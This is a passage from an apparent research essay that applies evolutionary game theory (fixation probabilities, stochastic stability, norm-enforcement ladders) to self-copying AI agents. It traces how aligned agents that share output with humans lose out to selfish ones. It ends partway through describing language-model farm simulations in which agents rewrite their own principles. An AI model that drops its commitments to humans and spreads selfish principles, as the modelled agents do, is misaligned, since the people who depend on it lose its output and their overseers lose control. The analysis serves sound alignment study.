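Experiments with computer programs have produced the effect. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes an experiment in which researchers bred pairs of self-copying programs from common ancestors, one at a high mutation rate and the other at a low rate. The programs bred at the high rate reproduced more slowly, but they won when the two competed at a high enough mutation rate. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that lethal mutations became less frequent as a population of networks evolved, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more frequent.

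This suggests that designers should make alignment robust to small changes in wording, even if that lowers performance somewhat. But selfishness can be more robust to such changes than alignment is. In the original example with μ above 0.1, selfish agents win although they are less fit, because their copies are always selfish. A high mutation rate favours selfishness if most rewordings of an aligned agent's instructions weaken its commitments and few rewordings of a selfish agent's instructions create any.

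### Keeping an equilibrium in a coevolutionary algorithm

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they use evolution to search for good strategies. A *coevolutionary algorithm* keeps two competing populations, such as attackers and defenders of a computer network. In each generation it selects pairs that do well and copies them with random changes. The algorithm may find an equilibrium and then lose it through mutation. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) shows how low the mutation rate must be to prevent this.

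Benford and Lehre call an algorithm γ-stable if, once at least a proportion γ of all possible attacker–defender pairs are at the equilibrium, the proportion almost certainly stays above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size. They proved that, in large problems with a single equilibrium pair and standard kinds of mutation, no method of selection makes an algorithm γ-stable if mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged with probability less than γ.

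Actual methods need more accurate copying than that. One algorithm draws two pairs at random and keeps the first, unless replacing one of its members with the corresponding member of the second pair would improve that side's payoff. For games with a single strict equilibrium pair, it is γ-stable if

q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

The formula guarantees that half the pairs stay at the equilibrium only if mutation leaves at least 80% of selected pairs unchanged. Guaranteeing 81% requires at least 86% to be unchanged. For a share of a quarter or less, the formula gives no guarantee at any mutation rate. A quarter of the pairs corresponds to half of each population if the two populations have equal shares at the equilibrium. The algorithm, like the closed-trade population, may therefore need a majority at the equilibrium before selection can reliably keep it there.

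These bounds cover the worst case, and Benford and Lehre constructed games in which the condition is exact. In these games, if γ is at most 9/16 and copying is less accurate than the formula requires, the equilibrium soon almost disappears from the populations. The requirement is less strict in other games. They ran this algorithm and one other on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each combination of γ and q. The boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium always lay between their theoretical limits for such games, but its position varied by game. In some games, the algorithms kept the equilibrium even when its starting share was very small.

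Benford and Lehre had to know the equilibrium before running these tests so that they could count how many pairs were at it. An operator of AI agents would likewise need a reliable test for alignment before measuring how often copying destroys it. The error rate might also evolve without the operator changing it. Benford and Lehre cite an earlier experiment with a version of the first algorithm whose mutation rate could evolve. The rate settled just below the error threshold, although the algorithm was not given the threshold's value.

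## Finite populations and the long run under rare mutation

In an infinitely large closed-trade population with s = 0.5, a few selfish mutants always disappear. In a population of ten, they usually disappear but can take over, and if mutation never stops, some eventually will. To find the long-run fraction of time a finite population spends aligned, we need the probability that one mutant's descendants replace everyone else.

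### One birth and one death at a time

Biologists usually calculate this chance with the *Moran process*, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population has a constant size N. At each step, one agent copies itself, with each agent's chance of being the one proportional to its fitness. The copy replaces an agent picked at random. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, point out that the same process describes imitation. An agent picked at random reconsiders its strategy, and its chance of choosing each strategy is proportional to the total payoff of the agents using it.

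Suppose that k agents are mutants with fitness f and the other N − k are residents with fitness g. Without further mutation, k changes by at most one per step and eventually reaches either zero or N, which is fixation. For k to rise, a mutant must reproduce and its copy must replace a resident, which has a probability proportional to kf(N − k). For k to fall, a resident must reproduce and its copy must replace a mutant, which has a probability proportional to (N − k)gk. Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio of loss to gain,

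rₖ = g/f.

Let φₖ be the chance of fixation starting from k mutants. If we ignore the steps where nothing changes, φₖ is the average of φₖ₊₁ and φₖ₋₁, with weights in the ratio 1 to rₖ. Rearranging gives

φₖ₊₁ − φₖ = rₖ(φₖ − φₖ₋₁).

Since φ₀ is zero, the first increment is φ₁, and each later increment is φ₁ multiplied by all the ratios up to that point. The N increments add up to 1, because a population of N mutants has already reached fixation. Therefore

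φ₁ = 1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₍N−1₎).

A neutral mutant has rₖ = 1 throughout, so its chance of fixation is 1/N.

In the open-trade game, a selfish mutant has rₖ = 1 − s at every step, and the formula simplifies to s/[1 − (1 − s)^N]. With s = 0.1 and N = 100, the mutant has a 10% chance of taking over, ten times that of a neutral mutant. Selection favours selfish agents whatever their share of the population, but nine out of ten such mutants still die out by chance while they are few. An aligned mutant in an all-selfish population of the same size has about a three in a million chance of taking over.

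### Fixation in the closed-trade game

In the closed-trade game, k selfish mutants have fitness k/N and the aligned residents have fitness (1 − s)(N − k)/N, so

rₖ = (1 − s)(N − k)/k.

With N = 10 and s = 0.5, this ratio is 4.5 for one selfish mutant, 2 for two, 1.2 for three and 0.75 for four. The number of selfish mutants is therefore more likely to fall than to rise until it reaches four.

Multiplying the first j ratios together gives (1 − s)^j times the number of ways to choose j items from N − 1. By the binomial theorem, these products add up to (1 + 1 − s)^(N−1). Chassang obtains the fixation probability of one selfish mutant in this way:

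φ(selfish) = (2 − s)^−(N−1).

For one aligned mutant in an all-selfish population, the ratio is (N − k)/[(1 − s)k], and the same steps give

φ(aligned) = [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

With N = 10 and s = 0.5, a selfish mutant takes over with probability 0.026 and an aligned one with probability 0.00005. Selection opposes both, since a neutral mutant would take over with probability 0.1. But the selfish mutant is 512 times as likely to take over as the aligned one.

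### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

The ordinary ESS test asks only whether selection opposes a rare mutant. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, proposed a version for a population of size N with two conditions:

1. A single mutant has lower fitness than the residents.
2. The mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

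The second condition is needed because a mutant may do badly when rare but so well once common that its overall chance of takeover is higher than a neutral mutant's. In large populations, a strategy that meets both conditions also passes the ordinary test, but the reverse does not hold. In very small populations, neither implies the other. With only two agents, for example, each type meets only the other type, so how well a type does against its own kind has no effect. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) counted eight possible patterns of selection between two types in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one. They also found that the same payoff matrix can produce different patterns at different population sizes.

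Both the all-aligned and the all-selfish states are stable by this standard when N = 10 and s = 0.5. Like the ordinary test, this standard cannot rank them.

The second condition has a simple form when selection is weak. Nowak and colleagues write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the contribution of the game to fitness. Agents might have a small w if most of their growth came from something other than trade. For small w, the fixation formula becomes approximately

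φ₁ = 1/N + (w/N²) Σ (N − k)Dₖ,

where Dₖ is the mutants' payoff minus the residents' payoff when there are k mutants. States with few mutants have the most weight, because every mutant line has to pass through them and many get no further. In a large population the weights are proportional to 1 − x, where x is the mutants' share, and the average of x under these weights is one third. In a game where each type does best against itself, D is negative below some share x* and rises in a straight line through zero there. The sum is therefore positive exactly when x* is less than one third. This is the *one-third law*: under weak selection in a large population, a mutant's chance of fixation is better than neutral if its invasion barrier is below one third.

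Tit-for-tat is a hopeful example. With the ten-round payoffs used earlier, selection favours it over constant defection once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population. Under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player is therefore more likely than a neutral mutant to replace a whole population of defectors, even though constant defection passes the ordinary ESS test against tit-for-tat.

In the closed-trade game, the all-aligned state fails the one-third test when s exceeds one half, because the barrier against selfish mutants then falls below one third. The exact condition that Nowak and colleagues give for finite N puts the same limit on s for every population of more than two. So if agents give away more than half their output and selection is weak, the all-aligned state is an ESS in the ordinary sense but not in the finite-population sense. The effect can be small, though. With s =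 0.9, N = 100 and w = 0.01, a selfish mutant is only about 13% more likely to take over than a neutral one. The all-selfish state passes the test for every s, because the barrier against aligned mutants is always at least one half.

Chassang's formulas assume strong selection, since trade is the only source of growth. Alignment does better under this assumption. A selfish mutant's chance of takeover stays below that of a neutral mutant until s reaches 0.71 in a population of ten, and until it reaches 0.95 in a population of 100. This agrees with the result in *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) that the finite-population test becomes equivalent to the ordinary one under strong selection. To apply the one-third law to real agents, one would first have to know how strongly the agents' trading income affects how often operators copy them. According to *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary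 Games*, even the ranking of strategies by how common they are can change as selection becomes stronger.

*Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that the law holds for many ways agents might reproduce, including several processes with one birth and one death at a time and models where a whole generation reproduces at once. But the law assumes a constant population size. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that stronger selection could increase a mutant's chance of takeover even when its barrier was a third or more. The number of AI agents is unlikely to stay constant, so this exception may apply to them.

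A large population does not, in general, remove the need for the second condition. For a fixed payoff matrix, the chance that a mutant replaces a strict equilibrium tends to zero as N grows. But Nowak and colleagues show that for any given N, a lone mutant's chance can approach one half under weak selection if mutants earn enough from each other. In *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, Molina and Earn (2021) proved that there is no population size above which checking for invasion alone is generally enough, even when mutations have very small effects. Biologists have often assumed that it is enough in that case.

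### The long-run aligned share

When mutation is rare, a population spends nearly all its time in one of the two pure states. An all-aligned population produces selfish mutants at some rate, and each has the chance φ(selfish) of taking over. An all-selfish population produces aligned mutants, and each has the chance φ(aligned). In the long run, the population must switch in each direction equally often. If the two mutation rates are equal, the fraction of time it spends aligned is therefore

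φ(aligned)/[φ(aligned) + φ(selfish)] = (1 − s)^(N−1)/[1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)].

With N = 10 and s = 0.5, the population is aligned 1/513 of the time in the long run. For any s above zero, this fraction tends to zero as N grows, which is Chassang's instability result. Refusing to trade with selfish agents protects an aligned population from direct invasion, but a large population with persistent mutation is still almost never aligned in the long run. Chassang also computed the long-run shares numerically with lenient aligned agents as a third type. In a population of 30, with 12 agents replaced each period and s = 0.5, enforcement again had almost no long-run share.

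Surprisingly, the open-trade game has exactly the same long-run share, even though the two games behave very differently under every other test. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of r₁ through r₍N−1₎. In the open-trade game, each rₖ is 1 − s. Refusing to trade multiplies rₖ by (N − k)/k, where k is the number of selfish agents, so it helps aligned agents when they are the majority and harms them equally when they are the minority. In a population of ten, this factor is 9 when k is 1 and 1/9 when k is 9, 4 when k is 2 and 1/4 when k is 8, and so on. The factors cancel in pairs, which leaves the product unchanged.

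Refusal does make both kinds of takeover much rarer. The last two columns of the table give the average number of selfish mutants that appear before one takes over.

| N | s | Long-run aligned share, both games | Mutants per takeover, open trade | Mutants per takeover, closed trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 7 | 323 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 10 | 46 trillion |
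| 50 | 0.5 | practically 0 | 2 | 425 million |

In the closed-trade game, a larger population therefore has a lower aligned share in the long run, but if it starts aligned, it takes far longer to turn selfish. Which effect matters depends on how long the agents will be around.

Chassang's fitness formulas let a lone mutant find a willing partner one time in N. In the set-up of Nowak and colleagues, agents cannot play against themselves, so a lone mutant in the closed-trade game would have no partner and, if trade were the only source of fitness, no growth. A takeover would then need a second mutant to appear before the first one died. Under this assumption, the ratio of selfish to aligned time falls from 512 to 128 when N = 10 and s = 0.5. Takeovers in both directions become much rarer, but the population still spends most of its time in the selfish state.

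### Unequal mutation rates

The formula also assumes that each type mutates into the other equally often. If selfish copies turn aligned R times as often as aligned copies turn selfish, the work of Fudenberg and colleagues implies that the long-run odds of being aligned are

R(1 − s)^(N−1).

Suppose s = 0.1 and a designer makes aligned agents copy themselves a hundred times as reliably as selfish ones. In the long run, a population of ten is then aligned 97% of the time instead of 28%. A population of 50 is aligned 36% of the time, and one of 100 only 0.3%. Accurate copying can outweigh a fitness disadvantage in a small population, but the exponential term eventually outweighs any fixed ratio R as the population grows.

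In *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) extended the method to any number of types. They proved that, under rare mutation, the method needs only the chance that a single mutant of each type takes over a population consisting entirely of one other type, so states with three or more types don't affect the result. In one of their examples, three types mutate into each other equally often, and a population of ten consists entirely of the first type 72% of the time and of the second 6% of the time. Making the second type's mutations a hundred times rarer raises its share to 87%. In a population of 50 with equal mutation rates, the third type's share is about 92%, and the same change raises the second type's share from nearly zero to only 0.4%.

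### Counting mutations

In economics, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed another way to study the long run in 1990, called stochastic stability. They fix the population size, find the fraction of time that the population spends in each state under a small mutation rate, and then let that rate tend to zero. A state is *stochastically stable* if its fraction does not also tend to zero. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, applied this method to populations where agents who revise their behaviour move towards the behaviour with the highest current payoff.

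In such a population, mutation is the only source of chance, and selection always reverses a small number of mutations. The population can leave a stable state only if enough agents mutate at nearly the same time to push it over the invasion barrier. The closed-trade game with s = 0.5 has barriers of one third and two thirds, so leaving the aligned state takes about N/3 mutations and returning to it takes about 2N/3. If μ is the chance that an agent mutates in a given period, the probabilities of leaving and returning are roughly proportional to μ^(N/3) and μ^(2N/3). The ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as μ tends to zero, so only the all-selfish state is stochastically stable.

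In a population of ten, leaving the aligned state takes four simultaneous mutations, and returning to it takes seven. Suppose that μ = 0.001 and that every agent switches to the type with the higher payoff in each period. The chance that four particular agents mutate together is 10⁻¹², and there are 210 such groups, so the population leaves the aligned state about once in five billion periods. A return is nearly two billion times less likely.

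Mutation counting does not apply to the Moran process, because a single mutant can take over by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that in this process the population spends a positive share of its time in each pure state at every finite N, however rare mutation becomes. With s = 0.1 and N = 10, it still spends 28% of its time in the aligned state. Both states are therefore stochastically stable by the strict definition, and the aligned state's share approaches zero only if the population also becomes large. Chassang's conclusion against norm enforcement concerns this large-population limit.

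The two approaches can favour different states. Counting mutations always favours the *risk-dominant* strategy, the one that does better when half the population uses each strategy. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the strategy with the higher fixation probability under weak selection is also the one with the larger basin of attraction. This can fail under strong selection, as in the following example from Fudenberg and colleagues.

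| Payoff to | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 24 |

In the long run, a large population under the Moran process spends almost all of its time with everyone playing A, even though a population of B players earns more than a population of A players. B is also risk-dominant, since it averages 12.5 in an evenly split population and A averages 12. But a rare A player earns a third as much as the B players around it, while a rare B player earns a sixteenth as much as the A players around it, so A has a much better chance of recovering when it is rare.

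The two methods agree in the closed-trade game, because the selfish type is risk-dominant and has the higher fixation probability. An aligned agent in a small minority is unfit because it gives output away and refuses most of its potential partners. A designer might be able to avoid both disadvantages by making the agent's behaviour depend on how many other agents are aligned.

### How long the long run takes

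A population that starts aligned stays aligned for its first years, whatever share of time it spends aligned in the long run. How long it stays aligned depends on the population size, the mutation rate and, less obviously, when mutation happens.

Suppose that agents mutate only in copying, with probability μ = 0.001, and call N births a generation. An aligned population then produces Nμ selfish mutants per generation, so the expected wait for a selfish takeover is approximately

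1/[Nμφ(selfish)].

With s = 0.5, the wait is about 4,000 generations for a population of ten and over 8 billion for a population of 50. The second figure is too high because the formula assumes that each mutant's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. In a population of 50, a second selfish mutant sometimes arrives in time to trade with the first, which reduces the wait to about 2 billion generations. In the open-trade game, the wait is about 40 generations.

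On these assumptions, an aligned population of 50 that refuses selfish partners would last longer than any institution that might rely on it, so it hardly matters that its long-run aligned share is practically zero.

The conclusion changes if mutations are timed differently. In Chassang's model, every agent can mutate in every period, but only one agent is replaced. With 50 agents, an average life lasts 50 periods, so a mutation probability of 0.001 per agent per period adds up to about 5% over a lifetime. The expected wait for a selfish takeover is about 50,000 periods, or 1,000 generations. Selection has too little time between mutations to remove selfish agents, and the population usually contains two or three of them. Chassang's proof shows that the fraction of time the population spends in mixed states is at most of the order of N²μ, which must be small for the rare-mutation formulas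 to apply. N²μ is 0.1 in a population of ten and 2.5 in a population of 50.

Estimating how long alignment will last therefore requires the number of mutations per copy. An operator who knows only that agents change type once in a thousand days cannot tell whether selection has days or years to respond.

Hawk–Dove also shows that the long-run outcome depends on how rare mutation is relative to population size. Under the replicator equation, the population settles into a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves. But if N is fixed and μ tends to zero, it spends almost all its time as either all Hawks or all Doves, because chance eventually eliminates one type and the next mutant of that type takes a very long time to appear. For a fixed mutation rate, however small, Fudenberg and colleagues expect a large enough population to stay near the mixture. They also note that a large population under the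 Moran process is likely to follow the path of the replicator equation for a long time before chance moves it away.

The greatest weakness of the long waiting times is the assumption that mutations are independent. The estimate of 2 billion generations is so high because 17 selfish agents have to accumulate one at a time while selection works against them. A faulty revision of shared instructions could turn that many selfish at once. If such a revision occurs every 10,000 generations, the frequency of these revisions determines how long alignment lasts, almost regardless of a single mutant's fixation probability.

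### Mutation rates that depend on the state

The results from counting mutations also depend on an assumption about mutation rates. As long as the ratio between the two rates stays bounded, it has no effect on which state is stochastically stable. But James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that rare mutation can select any strict equilibrium if mutation rates may depend on the state of the population, so that one state's mutations can become infinitely rarer than another's. Fudenberg and Imhof contrast this with processes in which a single mutant can take over, where even a bounded ratio affects the long-run shares.

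Suppose that aligned agents become selfish with probability ε, and that members of a selfish population become aligned with probability δ. With s = 0.5, the chance of leaving the aligned state is roughly proportional to ε^(N/3), and the chance of returning to it is roughly proportional to δ^(2N/3). Returns are therefore more likely than exits if δ is greater than √ε. If ε is one in 10,000, for example, δ must exceed one in 100. If δ is two in 100 and the population is 30, returns are about a million times as likely as exits, which reverses the conclusion against alignment.

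Bergin and Lipman's result is usually taken as a criticism of stochastic stability, since a theory that can select any strict equilibrium predicts very little until someone measures the mutation rates. The result is more encouraging for a designer, because mutation here includes deliberate changes. People who left aligned agents alone but rewrote agents' instructions once most had turned selfish would create this kind of difference in mutation rates. They would need to detect the change and still have the power to reverse it.

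Unassisted mutation may well be biased the other way, towards selfishness. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) re-examined two well-known earlier models of cooperation, one of reciprocity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one of costly punishment in a group project. Both had assumed that every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability. Under other reasonable patterns of mutation, both models produced less cooperation.

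### Trading only with neighbours

A common objection to stochastic stability is that the long run would take absurdly long to arrive, as the five billion periods for a population of only ten suggest. Glenn Ellison answered this objection in 1993 by showing that the wait need not grow exponentially with population size if agents interact only with a few neighbours, because a handful of mutants can then form a local majority and spread from there.

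Fudenberg and Imhof analyse the simplest case, a ring with an odd number of agents in which each deals only with its two neighbours and then switches to the better reply. Suppose everyone on the ring starts aligned in the closed-trade game, and one agent turns selfish. Each of its neighbours now has one selfish and one aligned partner. Staying aligned would earn 1 − s from the aligned partner, while turning selfish would earn 1 from the selfish one, so both neighbours turn selfish. The original mutant has two aligned neighbours and turns back, but it becomes selfish again a round later because its neighbours are now selfish. Selfishness spreads around the ring in both directions, then fills the gaps between selfish agents after the two sides meet. After N − 1 rounds every agent is selfish.

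One selfish mutation is therefore enough to turn the whole ring selfish, however large it is. With 51 agents and a mutation probability of 0.001 per agent per round, the first selfish mutant appears after about 20 rounds on average, and all the agents are selfish about 50 rounds later. An aligned mutant on an all-selfish ring does not spread, because its neighbours earn more by staying selfish, and it becomes selfish again in the next round.

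Refusal fails on the ring because a selfish agent is one of its neighbour's two potential partners, whereas in a well-mixed population of 51 it is only one of 50. The result depends on agents changing their behaviour to suit their current neighbours, which agents with fixed instructions would not do. If agents do adapt in this way, an operator could make an aligned population last longer by having its agents change trading partners often.

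## Agents that refuse to trade with the unaligned

In the closed-trade game, refusing to trade with selfish agents protects an aligned majority unless lenient agents, which trade with anyone, become too common. A designer could add a rule against trading with lenient agents, but copies could lose that rule too, and protecting it would take yet another rule. Chassang built the farming model behind the closed-trade game to find out whether any set of rules avoids this regress.

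### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each period, every farm plants its crop and then meets a random farm that grows the other one. If both agree to trade, each makes beer; otherwise neither does. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. A fixed number of farms die, and the others compete for the vacant places, with chances proportional to what they invested in expansion. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won its place.

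The mathematical version uses preferences in place of written principles. An agent puts a weight α on human consumption and gives humans the share s that maximises log(1 − s) + α log s, which is s = α/(1 + α), so an agent with a weight of 0 keeps everything and one with a weight of 1 gives away half. A second preference adds to or subtracts from the value of a trade depending on the partner's type, and the agent refuses the trade if the total is negative.

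In this model, refusing to trade works only by slowing the growth of the types that aligned agents refuse. Agents never refuse a trade to influence anyone's later behaviour, and their partners couldn't respond anyway, because they act on inherited principles.

### A ladder of rules

Chassang describes each type by a list of rules that it either has or lacks:

- Rule 0: share with humans.
- Rule 1: refuse partners that lack rule 0.
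- Rule 2: refuse partners that lack rule 1.
- Further rules continue in the same way, each demanding the one before it.
- The self-referring rule: refuse partners whose rules fall short of your own, including this one.

Suppose every agent has rules 0 to 3 but not the self-referring rule, and a mutant drops rule 3. Only an agent with rule 4 would refuse to trade with the mutant, and no agent has rule 4, so the mutant keeps all its trading partners. It is also at least as willing to trade as before. Its fitness is therefore never lower than the other agents' fitness, so the ratio of mutants to the original type never falls. The population does not return to its original state, so it is not evolutionarily stable.

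Once agents without rule 3 have taken over, the same argument applies to rule 2 and then to rule 1. When only sharing is left, a mutant that drops rule 0 has fitness 1 in a population whose fitness is 1 − s, so it spreads quickly. The earlier steps may be much slower, because dropping the top rule brings no advantage while everyone obeys every rule, and the mutant can spread only by drift. The proof shows that a population can lose any finite ladder of rules from the top down, but not how long this takes.

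The self-referring rule also covers itself, so no further rule is needed to enforce it. If every agent has the full list, they all refuse to trade with a mutant that drops any part of it, even the self-referring rule. The mutant can trade only with copies of itself, so selection removes it as long as its share of the population is below the invasion barrier of (1 − s)/(2 − s). An all-aligned population with this rule is therefore evolutionarily stable, but so is the all-selfish population.

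The same regress arises in research on human cooperation. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) considers people who cooperate but leave the punishing of cheats to others. Punishing these people too only moves the problem up a level. Henrich and Boyd accepted that a rule with infinitely many levels would work in theory, but doubted that anyone follows one. This objection is weaker for agents with written instructions, because a phrase such as "including a rule like this one" can cover every level. The agents still have to understand the phrase, and in Chassang's simulations the simpler language models struggled to interpret their partners' trading rules.

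Henrich and Boyd proposed a different solution, based on a slight tendency to copy whatever most people do. If p is the share of people who follow a practice, it changes each generation by

p(1 − p)[(1 − a)D + a(2p − 1)],

where D is the practice's payoff advantage, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a is the weight people put on copying the majority. To sustain cooperation without punishment, a would have to exceed one half, and then no new practice could ever spread. Punishing is much easier to sustain, because in a cooperative group people need to do it only when someone defects by mistake. The weight required is roughly the error rate multiplied by the cost of punishing and divided by the cost of being punished. If people make mistakes 1% of the time, and punishing costs half as much as being punished, that is 0.5%.

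Each further level of punishment is used only after another mistake, so sustaining it requires less and less weight on conformity. At some level, even a very weak tendency to conform is enough. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

Copying the majority could likewise protect refusal among AI agents. In the closed-trade game, a lenient agent's fitness exceeds a strict one's by (1 − s)u, where u is the selfish share. With s = 0.5 and u = 1%, the difference is 0.005, so a weight of slightly more than 0.5% on copying the majority would keep an almost entirely strict population strict. Copying would also help preserve a selfish majority.

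### Why human punishment is an easier case

Altruistic punishment is when people punish non-cooperators at a loss to themselves, with no prospect of a later benefit. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) starts from evidence that people do this even when they interact only once. This was puzzling because existing models suggested that altruistic cooperation among unrelated individuals could be stable only in small groups.

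Their explanation relies on competition between groups. Punishers do slightly worse than others in their own group, but groups with more punishers cooperate more and do better than other groups. A later paper, *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), explains why a modest group advantage can be enough. Where punishers are common, few people defect, so punishers seldom have to punish anyone and lose little by being willing to.

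Aligned agents have no such group advantage. With s = 0.1, if a selfish group and an aligned group started at the same size, the selfish group would be 2.9 times as large after ten generations. Competition between groups would therefore work against alignment, however well the aligned group enforced its rules.

The means of enforcement also differ. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* distinguishes fining defectors from excluding them from a shared benefit, and aligned agents in the farming game use exclusion. Each time an aligned agent refuses to trade, it loses the 1 − s that it would have invested in growth, and its selfish partner loses 1. As with human punishment, aligned agents lose little through enforcement when few agents are selfish. However, they still give up s when they share, no matter how common alignment becomes.

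### Enforcing only in a majority

The self-referring rule protects aligned agents only while they are the majority, and a finite population under rare mutation is still aligned for very little of the long run. To address this, Chassang proposes an agent that stops both sharing and refusing partners when its type is in the minority. He calls it a pragmatic norm enforcer; a plainer name is *conditional enforcer*.

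In his numerical example, conditional enforcers trade with everyone while they are less than half the population, and only with each other once they reach half. They start giving some of their output to humans when they reach 85% of the population. The fraction they give rises steadily to one half at 95% and stays there. In the table, p is the share of conditional enforcers in the population and σ is the fraction of output that each gives to humans.

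| Share of conditional enforcers, p | Their fitness | Selfish fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 85% | p | 1 − p |
| 85% and above | (1 − σ)p | 1 − p |

Conditional enforcers are at least as fit as selfish agents in every mixed population. In the first row, the two types behave identically. In the second, conditional enforcers have at least as many trading partners and give nothing away. In the third, they give away up to half their output, but by then selfish agents have very few partners. This holds if sharing starts no earlier than a share of 1/(2 − s̄), where s̄ is the largest fraction given, which is two thirds when s̄ = 0.5.

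The proof then uses the ratio of loss to gain from the Moran process. For conditional enforcers, this ratio is selfish fitness divided by their own fitness, which is at most 1 at every step. The product of these ratios is therefore also at most 1. It equals the chance that a selfish mutant takes over a population of conditional enforcers, divided by the chance that a conditional enforcer takes over a selfish population. If mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, then in the long run all agents are conditional enforcers, and sharing is full, at least half the time.

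The proof does not establish how far above one half the true figure is. In a population of 30 with these thresholds, the first 15 ratios are 1, the next ten fall from 14/16 to 5/25, and the last four are 0.168, 0.148, 0.122 and 0.069. Their product is about one in 15.6 million, so the population spends all but about that fraction of the long run in the aligned state, compared with about one part in 540 million for unconditional enforcers with s = 0.5. The bound of one half is exact only if the thresholds are so high that conditional enforcers behave selfishly until they make up the whole population.

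A single conditional enforcer takes over a selfish population of 30 with a probability of 5.4%, compared with 3.3% for a neutral mutant. Its type spreads by neutral drift for most of the way, because it acts like a selfish agent until its type makes up half the population. Until then, its principles about humans have no effect, so selection doesn't remove copies that have lost them.

People may enforce norms in a similar way. In the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, group members first signal whether they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have signalled. When punishers are rare, they lose some fitness by signalling but avoid fights that they would lose. In groups of 18 unrelated people, where cooperating produces a benefit twice as large as the cooperator's loss, punishers can persist only if they wait for at least three others to signal. Even then, they cannot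 spread from very low numbers unless group members are somewhat related. Where punishers persist, they raise average fitness, which aligned agents do not.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, observed such coordination develop among students. Groups of ten played a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund, exchange messages and punish others. The effectiveness of punishment depended on how many people joined in. Participants learned to coordinate punishment over successive groups, which in one experiment were connected by written advice that the experimenters read aloud.

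### A rival that never shares

Chassang's proof compares conditional enforcers only with selfish agents that trade with anyone. A more dangerous rival would follow the same trading rules as the conditional enforcers but give nothing to humans. It would trade with everyone while its own type was in the minority, and only with its own type once that type reached half the population. Chassang's method can be applied to this rival too.

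In a mixture of the two, the majority type refuses to trade with the other, so the two types never trade with each other. Conditional enforcers have fitness (1 − σ)p and the rival has 1 − p. Conditional enforcers are fitter when they make up more than half the population and less fit when they make up less. Each type therefore has an invasion barrier of 50% against the other, and counting mutations favours neither.

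The Moran process does favour one. In a population of 30 with k conditional enforcers, the loss-to-gain ratio is (30 − k)/k divided by 1 − σ. The first factor cancels over the whole range, as it did in the closed-trade game. What remains is the effect of sharing in the four mixed states where conditional enforcers share:

1/(0.917 × 0.75 × 0.583 × 0.5) ≈ 5.0.

The rival's long-run share is therefore about 83%, and the conditional enforcers' share is about 17%. Adding ordinary selfish agents as a third type, with equal mutation rates, doesn't change these figures, and the selfish agents' share is almost zero. In a population of 100, conditional enforcers share in more of the mixed states, so the odds against them rise to about 490 to 1. Against this rival, conditional enforcement fails in large populations for the same reason as unconditional enforcement, which is that sharing lowers the enforcers'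 payoff and the rival avoids that loss.

This failure could take a long time, though. In a population of 30 conditional enforcers, only one never-sharing mutant in about 108 million takes over, compared with one selfish mutant in 128,000 against unconditional enforcers with s = 0.5. Conditional enforcement still makes an aligned population last considerably longer, provided that mutations are rare and independent.

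A conditional enforcer needs to lose only one principle to become such a rival. There is also some evidence that refusing and sharing don't always occur together. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in which people who contributed nothing to a common fund punished others as much as contributors did. In Chassang's simulations, farms still refused many trades at the end, after most sharing had disappeared.

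The wording of the trading rule can make the rival less of a threat. "Trade only with agents like yourself" works as well for selfish agents as for aligned ones. But if the rule is "Refuse anyone who does not share with humans", an agent that kept the rule but stopped sharing would have to refuse its own copies. Aligned agents would refuse it too, so it would have no partners. To become dangerous, it would have to lose or rewrite both the trading rule and the principle of sharing with humans.

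### Simulations with language models

Chassang also ran the farming game with agents whose decisions were made by OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna. Each of the 100 farms had a *constitution*, a list of up to ten short principles in ordinary language. This list was also the farm's only memory, so the farm used it to record what it learned about which seeds grew best. Before trading, each farm could see its partner's constitution. It then decided what percentage of its beer to give to humans, in steps of ten.

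Each run lasted 100 rounds. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles, using only that round's results. All farms then revised their whole lists, with instructions to preserve existing principles and add new observations, and 40 farms changed hands. There were ten runs for each of four starting constitutions:

- Sharers had to give humans at least 50% of their beer.
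- Enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to giving at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refused partners that were not selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".
- Conditional enforcers gave 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. If the population had given less than 40% in the previous round, they accepted any partner that gave something.

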